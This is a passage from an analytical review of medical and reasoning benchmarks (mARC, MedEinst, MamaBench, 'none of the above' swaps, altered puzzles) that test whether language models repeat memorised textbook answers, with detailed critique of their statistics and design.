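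A stricter option, as in the appendicitis example, is to keep a control only if the model solves it in nearly every run. This rule would exclude nearly all pairs for a model that guessed between the two diagnoses, which would have a trap rate of 50% on single runs.

An average accuracy of 0.5 over several runs can mean that a model answers half of the questions correctly every time, or that it answers every question correctly half of the time. *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) makes this point in a study of what happens when the order of the answer options changes. It proposes "worst accuracy", the share of questions that a model gets right in every version. This is probably more useful than the average for a tool that a physician consults once per patient.

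### Subtracting the loss from harmless edits

Some errors on altered cases come from editing the text at all, not from the decisive change. The harmless versions, such as the one in which the patient lost a kidney instead of part of his colon, measure these errors. Suppose model A solves 80 controls, then misses 6 of their harmless versions (7.5%) and 32 of their altered versions (40%). The difference of 32.5 percentage points is the loss that comes with the decisive change.

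The tester should calculate the trap rate from only the pairs where the model also solved the harmless version. If A gave the remembered answer in 21 of those 74 pairs, its trap rate falls from 30% to 28%. The tester shouldn't subtract the 7.5% from the trap rate. The textbook answer is still right for the harmless version, so the model's errors on it can't be remembered answers.

Harmless versions also help check a model's correct answers to altered cases. If the model answers "Meckel's diverticulitis" for the patient who lost a kidney, it may be reacting to any mention of surgery, which makes its correct answer to the altered case less convincing. Counting how often an answer changes does not reveal this, so *Position, Not Provenance* (2026), an audit of medical models that read images, counts how often the answer changes to the one the edit implies. It notes that a coin flip would pass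 a test that only measures whether the answer changes.

The subtraction is fair only if the harmless edit is about as large as the decisive one. For edited medical vignettes, *Compared to What?* (2026) generates a separate paraphrase for each edit and tries to match the number of changed words or word pieces. When the decisive edit was an extensive rewrite, the paraphrases changed less text than it did. The paper acknowledges that this makes the effect of the decisive edit look larger than it is.

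A tester should also compare answers case by case, not just average accuracy. In *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026), a study of four models that read pathology slides, rewording the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy, because gains and losses cancelled out. *PSF-Med* (2026) found that two smaller general models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, also changed answers about medical images when the questions were reworded without changing their clinical meaning.

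The tester can estimate how often answers change at random by running the unedited controls twice and counting the changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes this type of check. It compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise.

### Errors that more data will not fix

More pairs and more runs narrow the interval, but they do not remove a bias in the test itself. Four such biases are common.

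**Ambiguous altered cases.** In cases like the one with the appendix stump, the scorer may count a defensible answer as a remembered one. These cases have a disproportionate effect on the trap rate because a good model will often give the defensible answer. If 4 of A's 24 remembered answers were on such cases, removing them would lower its trap rate from 30% to 26% (20 of 76). Physicians checked 1,500 of the MedEinst pairs and found 3.9% flawed. If the 3,883 pairs they did not check are similar, about 150 of them are flawed. That is too few to explain a trap rate near 50%, but it could affect a gap of two or three points between models.

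**An unusual answer format.** A model may fail because the answer options look strange rather than because the facts have changed. In the pathology study, accuracy collapsed when "none of the above" replaced the right option. One of the models, SlideChat, scored about as well without the slide as with it, so its collapse is weak evidence of how it reads slides. To separate the effect of the format from that of the changed facts, the tester can also offer "none of the above" in the control cases and make it the right answer to some unaltered questions.

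A model's scores are biased if it saw the test cases in training. Seeing the originals raises its control accuracy and may also raise its trap rate, while seeing the altered cases with their answers lowers its trap rate and raises its robust accuracy. To guard against both, a programme that NIST announced in July 2026 tests models on datasets their developers cannot access, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

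GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro voted on which MedEinst pairs to keep, and Chen and colleagues then tested all three on the remaining pairs. Each pair needed two of three votes, so a pair that GPT-5 wrongly rejected stayed in only if both other judges approved it. This probably favours the judges. A simple check is to score GPT-5 only on pairs that both other judges approved, since those would have been kept whatever its vote. GPT-5 also classified the reasoning errors of three models, including its own. Human experts checked a subset of those labels and agreed closely, but a judge from outside the test would have been better.

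## Clinical vignettes in which a changed finding overturns the classic diagnosis

The results of two medical tests, mARC and MedEinst, seem to contradict each other. On mARC, the strongest reasoning models of 2025 fell back on the textbook answer less often than weaker models did. Chen and colleagues conclude from MedEinst that stronger models fall back on it more often. Much of the disagreement comes from how each team built its cases.

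### What the mARC questions test

Kim and colleagues modelled the mARC questions on the US medical licensing exam. Each question does at least one of three things: it contradicts a familiar cue, as with the missing brain; it leaves out a fact that the test taker should ask for before acting; or it involves a familiar cut-off that does not apply to the patient.

One of the cut-off questions is about a man who has spent his whole life on a space station, so his blood pressure is normally about 90/60. He appears to be asleep. His heart rate is 40 beats a minute and his blood pressure is 75/59, described in the question as critically low by Earth's standards. The options are defibrillation, epinephrine, norepinephrine (a drug that raises blood pressure), establishing an airway, and trying to wake him up. GPT-4o chose norepinephrine, but the right answer is to try to wake him.

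GPT-4o took the unusual baseline into account. It wrote that a low reading in a man whose pressure is already low suggests shock, which is reasonable because 75/59 is below his own normal too. Its mistake was to reject waking him because this might not treat the low pressure. As Kim and colleagues explain, the first step with a patient who seems unconscious is to try to wake him. That is equally true on Earth, so the question, though set on a space station, contains no change that alters the right answer.

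The amputated-arm question has a similar weakness. The correct answer, giving fluids, is also the usual response to a blood pressure as low as the injured child's 55/30. o1 wrote this before choosing to recheck the reading because of the child's arms. The odd detail led the model away from the correct textbook action, which is nearly the reverse of falling back on a remembered answer. The correct option is also only the best of a poor set, because it offers "maintenance" fluids, the slow drip that covers a patient's daily needs, and a child with a pressure of 55/30 normally needs fluid fast.

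Of these three questions, only the one about the missing brain clearly includes a fact that rules out a familiar conclusion. Three of the 100 questions are a small sample, but they suggest that mARC accuracy also measures how well a model sets priorities and avoids inventing facts.

Five physicians took the test and averaged 66%. The best models of 2024 and early 2025 were DeepSeek-R1 at 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 50%, and o1 at 48%, all significantly below the physicians. Several other models scored near or below 20%, the score expected from guessing among five options. Medalpaca and Meditron, two models trained for medicine, scored close to zero because their answers wandered off topic, so their scores don't show whether they fall back on the textbook diagnosis.

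Kim and colleagues also measured each model's confidence by asking every question 15 times and counting how often its answers matched. Even for the best models, the rate of agreement was higher than the accuracy, so a user who trusts an answer because the model repeats it would trust many wrong ones.

### The re-test of January 2026

Shidara and colleagues gave the same 100 questions to newer models and set each reasoning model to its highest effort. Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 75%. Its score and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 Fast Reasoning did not differ significantly from the physicians' average. GPT-5.1 chose fluids for the injured child. Models without reasoning training still did poorly.

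Those four results don't show that the models equal physicians, because the physicians' average of 66% has a 95% interval of 55% to 75%. Only five physicians took the test: three internists, a paediatrician and a neurologist. They had two hours for 100 questions, or 72 seconds per question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the average reflects differences in effort as well as in reasoning ability.

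The interval for Claude 4.1 Opus, 74% to 76%, is so narrow that it probably reflects only the variation between 15 runs on the same questions. A different set of 100 similar questions would have given a different score. The Wilson interval for 75 correct answers out of 100, which accounts for this, is 66% to 82%.

Another doubt is that the newer models may have trained on the questions, which have been public since February 2025. Shidara and colleagues illustrate the improvement with two questions, one about the amputated arm and one about a suspected brain bleed in a patient on anticoagulants. The February 2025 preprint contains a question on each topic, with the right option marked. The non-reasoning models' poor scores don't rule out such training, because some of those models, such as GPT-4o, came out before the questions did.

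An independent run provides some evidence against widespread leakage. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested 61 models on a suite of medical questions that included mARC. The models averaged 37% on mARC and 78% on MedQA, a standard set of licensing-exam questions. Only one test with automatically checkable answers had a lower average. Many of the 61 models are small, so the low average is compatible with a score of 75% for the best ones. The result shows that a year online had not made the questions easy for models in general, but not whether any of the four leading models had seen them.

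The multiple-choice format also makes it easier for a model to ask for more information when it should. When mARC offers this as an option, the model only has to recognise it, and Shidara and colleagues count choosing it as a sign of flexible reasoning. In open questions, a model has to think of asking by itself. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) found in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* that five leading models often didn't. On 191 questions that physicians had written to provoke this error, the models gave inappropriate answers to an average of 78%, when they should have asked for more information, declined to answer or referred the patient. On 861 more ordinary health questions, the average was 30%.

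### The twenty questions that most physicians missed

On 20 of the mARC questions, at least three of the five physicians chose a wrong answer. The physicians averaged 36% on these questions and 73% on the other 80. The top five models in the re-test reliably answered 55% to 70% of the 20 correctly, meaning in at least 11 of 15 runs per question. Shidara and colleagues suggest that the models may be less prone to the Einstellung effect than people.

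The way the team picked the 20 questions undermines this comparison. If all 100 questions were equally hard and each physician had a 66% chance of getting any of them right, at least three of five physicians would be wrong on about 22 questions by chance alone. Physicians would average about 35% on those questions. Both figures are very close to the actual results. The 20 questions may therefore just be the ones that several physicians happened to get wrong, rather than questions that are especially likely to mislead people.

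DeepSeek-R1's results in the first study fit this explanation. It averaged 51% on the 20 questions and 52% on the whole test, so the 20 questions were about as hard for it as the rest. Any test taker whose errors are partly independent of the physicians' would look better than the physicians on questions selected because the physicians missed them. A fair comparison would also look at how the physicians did on the questions that the models missed.

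On the other 80 questions, at least three of the five physicians were right, so a baseline set by their majority vote would have been at least 80%, above every model's average.

Kim and colleagues looked for flaws in the 20 questions and found none. They argue that if a question were ambiguous or had the wrong answer marked as correct, both humans and models would split their answers. This is plausible for an ambiguous question. But if the marked answer were wrong, good physicians and good models would confidently agree on a different one and all be marked wrong. DeepSeek-R1 was consistently wrong on eight of the 20 questions, so those eight are worth checking with physicians who have not seen the answer key.

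### How Chen and colleagues built MedEinst

Chen and colleagues published MedEinst at ACL, a leading conference on language technology, in July 2026. Its 5,383 pairs cover 49 diseases, and the team built them in four stages:

1. They started from 226,814 patients in DDXPlus, a public collection of synthetic cases. They kept only patients for whom the estimated probabilities of the right diagnosis and its closest competitor differed by less than half a percentage point.
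2. A language model turned each structured record into a first-person account.
3. A language model found the phrase that separates the right diagnosis from the competitor and replaced it with a finding typical of the competitor.
4. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the edited account pointed to the competitor, and the team kept a pair if at least two of them said yes.

In one pair of vignettes, a 22-year-old smoker has sudden, knife-like chest pain that gets worse when he breathes in, a racing heart, low oxygen and a family history of pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). In the control case he has had a pneumothorax himself, and the right answer is another one. In the altered case he has instead had a deep vein thrombosis (a clot in a deep vein), and the right answer becomes pulmonary embolism (a clot that has travelled to the lung).

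The old clot makes an embolism much more likely, but it doesn't prevent a lung from collapsing, so a diagnostic system that Chen and colleagues built goes too far when it lists the clot as ruling out a pneumothorax. The patient is still a young male smoker with a family history of pneumothorax, all of which favours the original answer. A physician would order imaging before choosing a diagnosis, but the vignette includes no imaging results. A model that still answers "pneumothorax" may have ignored the clot, or it may have weighed it and made a defensible guess.

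Language models are not very good at writing such edits without help. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) asked six models to make the smallest change that would flip the answer to each of 150 clinical questions. Only 228 of the 900 attempts succeeded. In 385 of the failures the edit left the answer unchanged, in 175 it changed more than necessary, and in 104 the model restated the new answer without changing any clinical facts. Chen and colleagues gave their model a knowledge base and filtered its output, so their edits are probably much better, but the low success rate without such help makes the later checks important.

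The four board-certified physicians who checked a sample of the pairs may have found flaws in more than the reported 3.9%. Chen and colleagues count a pair as valid only if it passes seven yes-or-no checks, but the pass rates for individual checks ranged from 94.3% to 98.2%. At most 94.3% of the pairs can therefore have passed every check, so either at least 5.7% had a flaw or the rule was looser than described.

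The physicians reviewed the intended diagnoses but did not take the test themselves, so MedEinst has no human baseline. Agreeing that "pulmonary embolism" is appropriate for the young smoker is easier than choosing it unprompted. It is unknown how often physicians would give the classic diagnosis instead.

### What the 17 models did

The table lists the models by the share of control cases they solved. The last three columns split those solved controls by the model's answer to the altered version. All figures are percentages, and some rows don't add up to 100 because of rounding.

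| Model | Controls solved | Robust accuracy | Remembered answer (trap rate) | Right answer | Another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54 | 16 | 52 | 29 | 19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 11 | 61 | 20 | 19 |
| Kimi K2 | 48 | 12 | 47 | 26 | 27 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45 | 7 | 66 | 16 | 18 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44 | 11 | 54 | 26 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42 | 11 | 46 | 27 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 12 | 43 | 29 | 28 |
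| QwQ-32B | 41 | 11 | 45 | 27 | 28 |
| MedGemma-27B (medical) | 41 | 12 | 54 | 29 | 18 |
| Qwen3-235B | 41 | 11 | 43 | 28 | 29 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 | 12 | 43 | 29 | 27 |
| GLM-4.6 | 40 | 11 | 48 | 28 | 24 |
| DyLAN (several agents) | 32 | 8 | 42 | 25 | 33 |
| MDAgent (several agents) | 30 | 10 | 40 | 35 | 25 |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 28 | 6 | 54 | 22 | 24 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 15 | 3 | 37 | 21 | 42 |
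| Med42-8B (medical) | 7 | 1 | 44 | 18 | 38 |

GPT-5 solved about 2,920 of the 5,383 controls (54.3%). On the altered versions of those cases, it repeated the original diagnosis about 1,520 times, gave the new diagnosis about 850 times, and named some other disease about 560 times. It got 71% of the altered cases wrong, but its trap rate is 52% because that rate counts only repeats of the original diagnosis.

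Vals AI's *MedQA leaderboard* lists the model at 96% on MedQA, so a control score of 54% is very low. The filter in the first stage probably explains much of the difference, because it leaves many control cases that are close calls with no well-known answer, unlike the case of the 22-year-old with appendicitis. Repeating the original diagnosis on a close call is weaker evidence that the model is falling back on a textbook answer.

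The filter also makes GPT-5's trap rate hard to interpret, because a model that guessed between the two diseases would have a trap rate of 50%. GPT-5 was not simply guessing, since when it named one of the two diseases on an altered case, it chose the original one 64% of the time. This preference could come from a habit learned in training or from evidence that the edit left in place, such as the family history of pneumothorax.

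Because each altered case needed approval from two of the three judges, the judges must on average have approved at least two-thirds of the altered cases in the test. As test takers, the same models gave the new diagnosis in only 20% to 29% of the altered cases whose controls they had solved. They seem to accept the new diagnosis when someone proposes it but rarely propose it themselves. The familiar answer may have kept them from thinking of the new one. Alternatively, the judges may have approved any plausible diagnosis, in which case they would often have approved the original one too. Asking the judges about both diagnoses would distinguish these explanations.

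### Whether stronger models are more susceptible

Chen and colleagues summarise their results as "Stronger Priors, Stronger Blindness". They argue that more capable models learn the usual patterns so well that they overlook evidence that contradicts those patterns. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the most controls but had trap rates above 50%, higher than those of several weaker models.

The table gives this claim little support. Across the 15 single models, the correlation between the share of controls solved and the trap rate is 0.49, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That figure depends largely on Lingshu-7B and Med42-8B, which solved so few controls that we can learn almost nothing about medical reasoning from their results. Without them the correlation falls to 0.26, which could easily arise by chance with 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model at the time, had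 the lowest trap rate of the ten general models.

Another possible explanation for GPT-5's high trap rate is that it knows more medicine. It gave the right answer to 29% of the altered cases whose controls it had solved, the same share as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-32B, but it named a third disease less often. A model with more medical knowledge should more reliably narrow a case down to the two plausible diseases, and when it then picks the wrong one, its error counts as a remembered answer. This explanation doesn't fit Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was right on only 20% of its altered cases and so responded to the new evidence less often than most of the others.

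The paper also finds no meaningful correlation between a model's size and its robustness, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that scaling makes the problem worse. Qwen3 had a lower trap rate with 32 billion and 235 billion weights (43% for both) than with 14 billion (54%), while Lingshu's rose from 37% at 7 billion to 54% at 32 billion. OpenAI and Google have not published the sizes of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models behind the claim, so those models' results are not evidence about the effect of size.

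GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro probably had an advantage as judges, so their true trap rates may be higher than the published ones. But DeepSeek-R1 was also a judge, and its trap rate was a middling 46%, so this advantage does not settle the claim either way.

Trap rates depend on the disease as well as the model. Chen and colleagues found that these rates were consistently high for pneumonia, pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart), pulmonary embolism and early HIV infection, but varied widely between models for influenza. The researchers suggest that models learn false associations between general symptoms and common illnesses such as flu or anxiety. This could explain why a model misses an embolism, but not why it would keep diagnosing pericarditis, which is fairly uncommon. The direction of the error also matters to patients, because mistaking an embolism for anxiety can kill,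 whereas the opposite mistake leads to an unnecessary scan.

### Why the two tests disagree

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored not significantly differently from the physicians on mARC, but it had the highest trap rate of any general model on MedEinst. The choice of models therefore cannot fully explain the difference between the two tests' results.

The two tests require different kinds of reasoning. The missing brain rules out a bleed by definition, so a reasoning model that writes out "no brain, therefore no bleed" has solved most of the problem. The young smoker's old clot doesn't rule out any diagnosis and has to be weighed against a family history of pneumothorax. Writing out more steps doesn't tell a model how to weigh the two, and a model can use those steps to defend either answer. The gains on mARC may therefore be real but not carry over to MedEinst.

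The scores also measure different things. mARC has no control cases, so a model can improve its score by knowing more medicine or inventing fewer facts, while the MedEinst trap rate counts only remembered answers. A model could do better on mARC and worse on MedEinst without relying more or less on textbook answers.

In my reading of the numbers, "stronger" is the weak word in the dispute.

Shidara and colleagues use "strong" for models with more reasoning training, while Chen and colleagues use it for models that solve more controls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a reasoning model that solved only 42% of the controls, so it is strong by the first definition and middling by the second.

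### Newer models on pairs written by clinicians

*MamaBench* (Adewuyi, Sotome and colleagues, 2026) avoided two of MedEinst's weaknesses, because clinicians wrote every case and the team did not select for near ties. Its 217 pairs of cases are about mothers, babies and children, and are told in the patient's or parent's own words. In one, a parent describes a ten-day-old baby who was born with the help of a traditional birth attendant and now refuses to eat. To change the diagnosis, the clinicians replaced a symptom, made the illness more severe, or changed a risk factor, the timing or an accompanying disease.

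Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 82% of the control cases and GPT-5.4 solved 77%. Each then failed about 26% of the altered versions. GPT-5.4 made 43 errors in 168 cases (95% interval, 20% to 33%), so the test is too imprecise to distinguish the two models.

Adewuyi and colleagues call this figure the Bias Trap Rate, the name that Chen and colleagues use, but they count every wrong answer and not just the remembered one. To compare the two tests, one has to count every wrong answer in MedEinst too:

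| Model family | Errors on altered cases, MedEinst | Errors on altered cases, MamaBench |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 71% (GPT-5) | 26% (GPT-5.4) |
| Claude Sonnet | 71% (version 4.5) | 26% (version 4.6) |
| Kimi | 74% (K2) | 40% (K2.5) |
| GLM | 72% (4.6) | 50% (GLM-5) |

Each percentage is the share of altered cases that the model got wrong after solving the control. All four families did much better on MamaBench than on MedEinst, but the two benchmarks tested different models on different cases. Running GPT-5 on MamaBench, or GPT-5.4 on MedEinst, would show which difference mattered more. The families differed widely on MamaBench, which suggests that the model matters there. On MedEinst, all four failed about equally often, as one would expect if many of its cases were close to a toss-up.

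The trap rate of the two best models is at most 26% and could be much lower. Claude Opus 4.5 graded the answers, and Adewuyi and colleagues told it to be strict about details that change a patient's treatment. A model that named the right disease but the wrong severity could therefore fail a case in which the clinicians had only made the illness more severe. That error would be a remembered answer only if the model repeated the original severity. Publishing the wrong answers alongside the totals would let others calculate the trap rate.

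### Atypical patients in unaltered cases

Real, unedited cases also depart from the textbook. Older people with an infection often have no typical symptoms and instead fall, become confused or feel weak. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) presents a system that diagnoses patients through conversation. The paper analyzes the 162 cases in which none of the system's top four diagnoses matched the recorded one, and 21 of them (13%) involved an older patient with an atypical presentation. In one, the system attributed a fall and confusion to a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain or to Parkinson's disease, but the patient had a urinary tract infection without the usual pain on urinating.

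These cases resemble the altered ones above, because a familiar reading of the symptoms leads to the wrong disease. But an older patient's infection lacks a typical finding, whereas the altered cases contain a finding that contradicts the usual diagnosis. The system has to know how infections look in old age to answer correctly, so the error could just as well come from a gap in knowledge as from falling back on a textbook answer.

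The 13% is a share of the system's failures, not an error rate. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of older patients with atypical symptoms whom the system diagnosed correctly. Some of the 162 failures were only mismatched labels, for example when the system answered "heart failure" and the record said "congestive heart failure".

*Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a similar problem in blood cancer. The models consistently found the right category of disease but often stopped before identifying the subtype, which doctors need to choose further tests and treatment. The most frequent errors were premature closure and search satisficing (ending the search after one plausible finding). The paper offers anchoring as a partial explanation. However, a model might stop at the general category because it didn't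 request the test that would identify the subtype, not because it fell back on a common disease.

Paired versions of such cases would help tell these errors apart. A tester could take a case in which an older patient with a urinary infection is confused and has fallen, add the typical pain on urination, and leave everything else the same. If the model then diagnoses the infection, it can recognize the disease but depends on the typical symptom. If it still answers "Parkinson's disease", the confusion and the fall probably outweigh the other findings.

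## Exam questions with the known answer removed, and rewritten ethics puzzles

Writing a good altered case takes an expert, but replacing the right option in a multiple-choice question with "None of the other answers" takes a few seconds. The tester then checks whether the model chooses the new option, since all the others are wrong.

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct answer with "None of the other answers" in 100 questions from MedQA. A clinician confirmed that this was the right choice in 68 of them. In the paper's example, the original answer was "Reassurance". A doctor who is sure that the patient needs only reassurance can reject any test or drug on the list, so the new version should be no harder.

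Six models answered both versions in March and April 2025, with instructions to reason step by step:

| Model | Right with original options | Right with the answer removed | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 68 (93%) | 57 of 68 (84%) | 9 |
| o3-mini | 65 of 68 (96%) | 54 of 68 (79%) | 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 of 68 (88%) | 42 of 68 (62%) | 26 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 of 68 (93%) | 40 of 68 (59%) | 34 |
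| GPT-4o | 58 of 68 (85%) | 33 of 68 (49%) | 37 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 of 68 (81%) | 29 of 68 (43%) | 38 |

These counts are safer to quote than the article's running text, which mixes up the losses of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o. The article's confidence intervals are also unreliable, because their limits are multiples of 1/74, which a test of 68 questions can't produce.

Bedi and colleagues call even DeepSeek-R1's loss statistically significant. Whether it is depends on how many questions the model gained, meaning those it answered correctly only after they were altered, and they don't report that number. If it lost seven questions and gained one, the mid-p version of the McNemar test gives p = 0.04. If it lost eight and gained two, p = 0.07. The losses of the four models without reasoning training are large enough to be significant either way.

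They also don't report how many questions each model got right in both versions. Based on the totals, Llama 3.3 could have gotten anywhere from 24% to 43% right in both.

This test has no trap rate because the remembered answer is no longer on the list. A model that fails picks one of the original wrong options. It may have chosen the most familiar-looking option without working out the answer, or it may have worked out "reassurance", failed to find it, and picked the closest option. To tell these apart, a tester could first ask the question without any options.

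Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that really reasons should score equally well on both versions, because the clinical reasoning is the same. They also warn that models whose scores drop would be unreliable in clinics, where novel presentations are common. But the altered questions don't test this, because the patient is the same in both versions. A model could do very well on them and still get a mARC question wrong by ordering a CT scan for a man without a brain.

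### Why "none" may be a hard answer in itself

Students do worse on these questions too. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell from 61% to 42%, a loss of about a third, when "none of the above" was the right answer. The 28 models that Tam and colleagues tested lost between 30% and 50% of their accuracy on MMLU, with DeepSeek-V3 falling from 91% to 66% and Gemini 1.5 Pro from 90% to 60%. If a drop of this size proves that a model matches patterns instead of reasoning, it proves the same about the students, and the test doesn't reveal a peculiarity of language models.

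Tam and colleagues also used "none of the above" as one of the wrong options, and scores hardly changed. This suggests that its presence alone didn't confuse the models. However, a model that simply avoids the option would produce both results, because it would lose no points when the option is wrong and many when it is right.

In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) replaced the correct answer with a "none of the others" option in 13,346 MMLU questions and tested 16 models on them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy fell from 66% to 9%. Guessing among four options would have scored 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the correct option. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that such models learned in training that "none" is rarely the correct answer. This is also reliance on a familiar pattern, but the pattern concerns exams rather than the subject of the question.

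The wording of the option also matters. On Tam and colleagues' questions, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 13% when the option read "Answer not found" and 32% when it read "None of the above", although the questions tested the same knowledge both times.

Training can change this habit. Tam and colleagues trained a small Llama 3 model on questions with "none" options, some right and some wrong. With the more effective of their two methods, its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% where "none" was right and fell from 64% to 55% where "none" was wrong. The average of the two scores rose by ten points, so some of the improvement is real, but the model also became more likely to choose "none" when it was wrong.

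The swap can also spoil the question. One MMLU item asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind, and the options are a zygote, a blastocyst, an embryo and a fetus. With "a fetus" removed, "an embryo" is a sensible choice because it is the stage just before. Tam and colleagues give this as an example of a question to leave out. They had GPT-4o do most of the sorting, and report that it agreed with human labels on 72.4% of a sample, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa is agreement corrected for chance and can't be higher than the raw agreement, so the two figures can't both be right.

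Medical questions are especially prone to this problem because many ask for the *most appropriate* next step, and when that option is removed, the second best may be defensible. That is probably why 32 of Bedi and colleagues' 100 questions failed the clinician's check. Sánchez Salido and colleagues relied on a script that dropped questions whose options already included phrases such as "all of the above". If the same share of their questions were flawed, a perfect test taker could lose up to 32 points. The true share is probably lower, since more MMLU questions ask for plain facts.

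In Tam and colleagues' results, scores fell least in mathematics, and business ethics was among the subjects where they fell most (the paper gives its loss as both 48% and 66%). One can calculate a mathematics answer and then look for it on the list, but business ethics questions require comparing the options, and the best of a bad list still looks like an answer. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), which had made the same swap a year earlier, offers the general hypothesis that models answer multiple-choice questions by choosing the least incorrect option, which is roughly what exam instructions tell people to do.

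To measure memorisation, Sánchez Salido and colleagues repeated the experiment on 950 unpublished questions from Spanish university entrance exams. On average, the models lost 50% of their accuracy on these questions, compared with 57% on the public MMLU. The researchers took the gap as a sign that the models had seen MMLU in training. They may be right, although the two exams also differ in subject and difficulty. The 50% loss is more important than the gap, because the models could not have seen those questions before.

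The paper's own averages contradict its second argument. According to the abstract, accuracy fell more on questions in their original language than in translation, which would suggest that the models remembered the original text. But the average losses were slightly larger in translation for both MMLU (58.4% against 56.9%) and the Spanish exams (50.2% against 49.8%).

These losses are proportions of each model's starting score, which makes weak models look more robust than they are. Llama 2 7B fell from 40% to 29%, a smaller proportional loss (27.5%) than that of GPT-4o, which fell from 84% to 58%, but Llama 2's second score was close to chance. The paper names a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 as its most robust model (72% to 60%), although o3-mini got more questions right before and after the swap (89% to 65%).

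Sánchez Salido and colleagues also conclude that a model's size doesn't predict its robustness. The evidence is thin, because they class GPT-3.5 Turbo as large in one place and mid-sized in another, and OpenAI has not published the model's size. In *Can LLMs Reason Like Doctors?*, Merenda, Gomez-Perez and Rigau (2026) tested 77 models on three sets of medical questions, chosen partly to measure susceptibility to cognitive biases. They found that larger models did better but still had clear limits.

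### Ethics cases with the dilemma taken out

Soffer, Sorin and colleagues edited the story instead of the answer options. Their study, *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning*, appeared in *npj Digital Medicine* in July 2025. Mount Sinai, the New York hospital system whose medical school led the work, described one of the cases in a press release. It is a riddle from the 1970s in which a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon about to treat the boy exclaims, "I can't operate on him, he's my son." The riddle doesn't state the surgeon's sex, and many people fail to guess that the surgeon is the boy's mother.

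The team rewrote the riddle to state outright that the boy's father is the surgeon. Some models still answered that the surgeon must be the mother. This is a remembered answer, since it fits the famous version and contradicts the text the model was given. A lack of medical knowledge can't explain the error, because the question requires none. However, a model may have treated the statement as a mistake, since people don't usually give away the solution when they pose a riddle.

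The other published example is closer to hospital work. In the classic case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and doctors must decide whether to override them. The team changed the case so that the parents had already consented. Many models still recommended overriding the refusal.

The child receives the blood either way, so a scorer who checked only the treatment would have marked these answers correct. But the reasons are wrong, and a hospital that acted on them could do harm, for instance by seeking a court order against parents who had said yes. As with the missing brain, the remembered answer is a conclusion ("the parents refuse"), not an action.

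Mount Sinai's account gives no error rates, only that "some" models got the riddle wrong and "many" got the transfusion case wrong, so the examples show that the error happens in medical ethics but not how often. They are also extreme, because few stories on the web are repeated as often as the surgeon riddle, and most questions about consent have no standard text to fall back on.

### Puzzles that an edit makes easy

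Ordinary logic puzzles are good for studying the error because anyone can check the answers without professional knowledge. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made 97 well-known puzzles trivial by changing as little of each text as possible.

One puzzle has an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by one and raises the other by two, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by three. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero together, which is possible only if they started a multiple of three apart. The starting counts differ by 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no. The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead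 of 13. The purple and yellow ones can then pair off and all turn maroon, so the answer is yes.

Leading models of the time did well on the originals and poorly on the trivial versions, often because they reused steps from the harder solution. To check whether the models could do the easy reasoning at all, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the trivial puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons, for example, became fans of Spurs, Arsenal and Chelsea who switch clubs when they meet. Every model did better on the rewritten puzzles, so the models could handle the logic at least some of the time, and the resemblance to a famous puzzle was part of what misled them. Neither MedEinst nor mARC has such a control, but it would be easy to add one by putting the altered facts in a patient case that doesn't resemble the textbook one.

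*Recitation over Reasoning* reports scores on a similar test of 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese. One original asks when two cars will meet if they leave cities 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet. OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of the originals and 30% of the altered problems. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 77% to 27%. The average loss was 52 percentage points.

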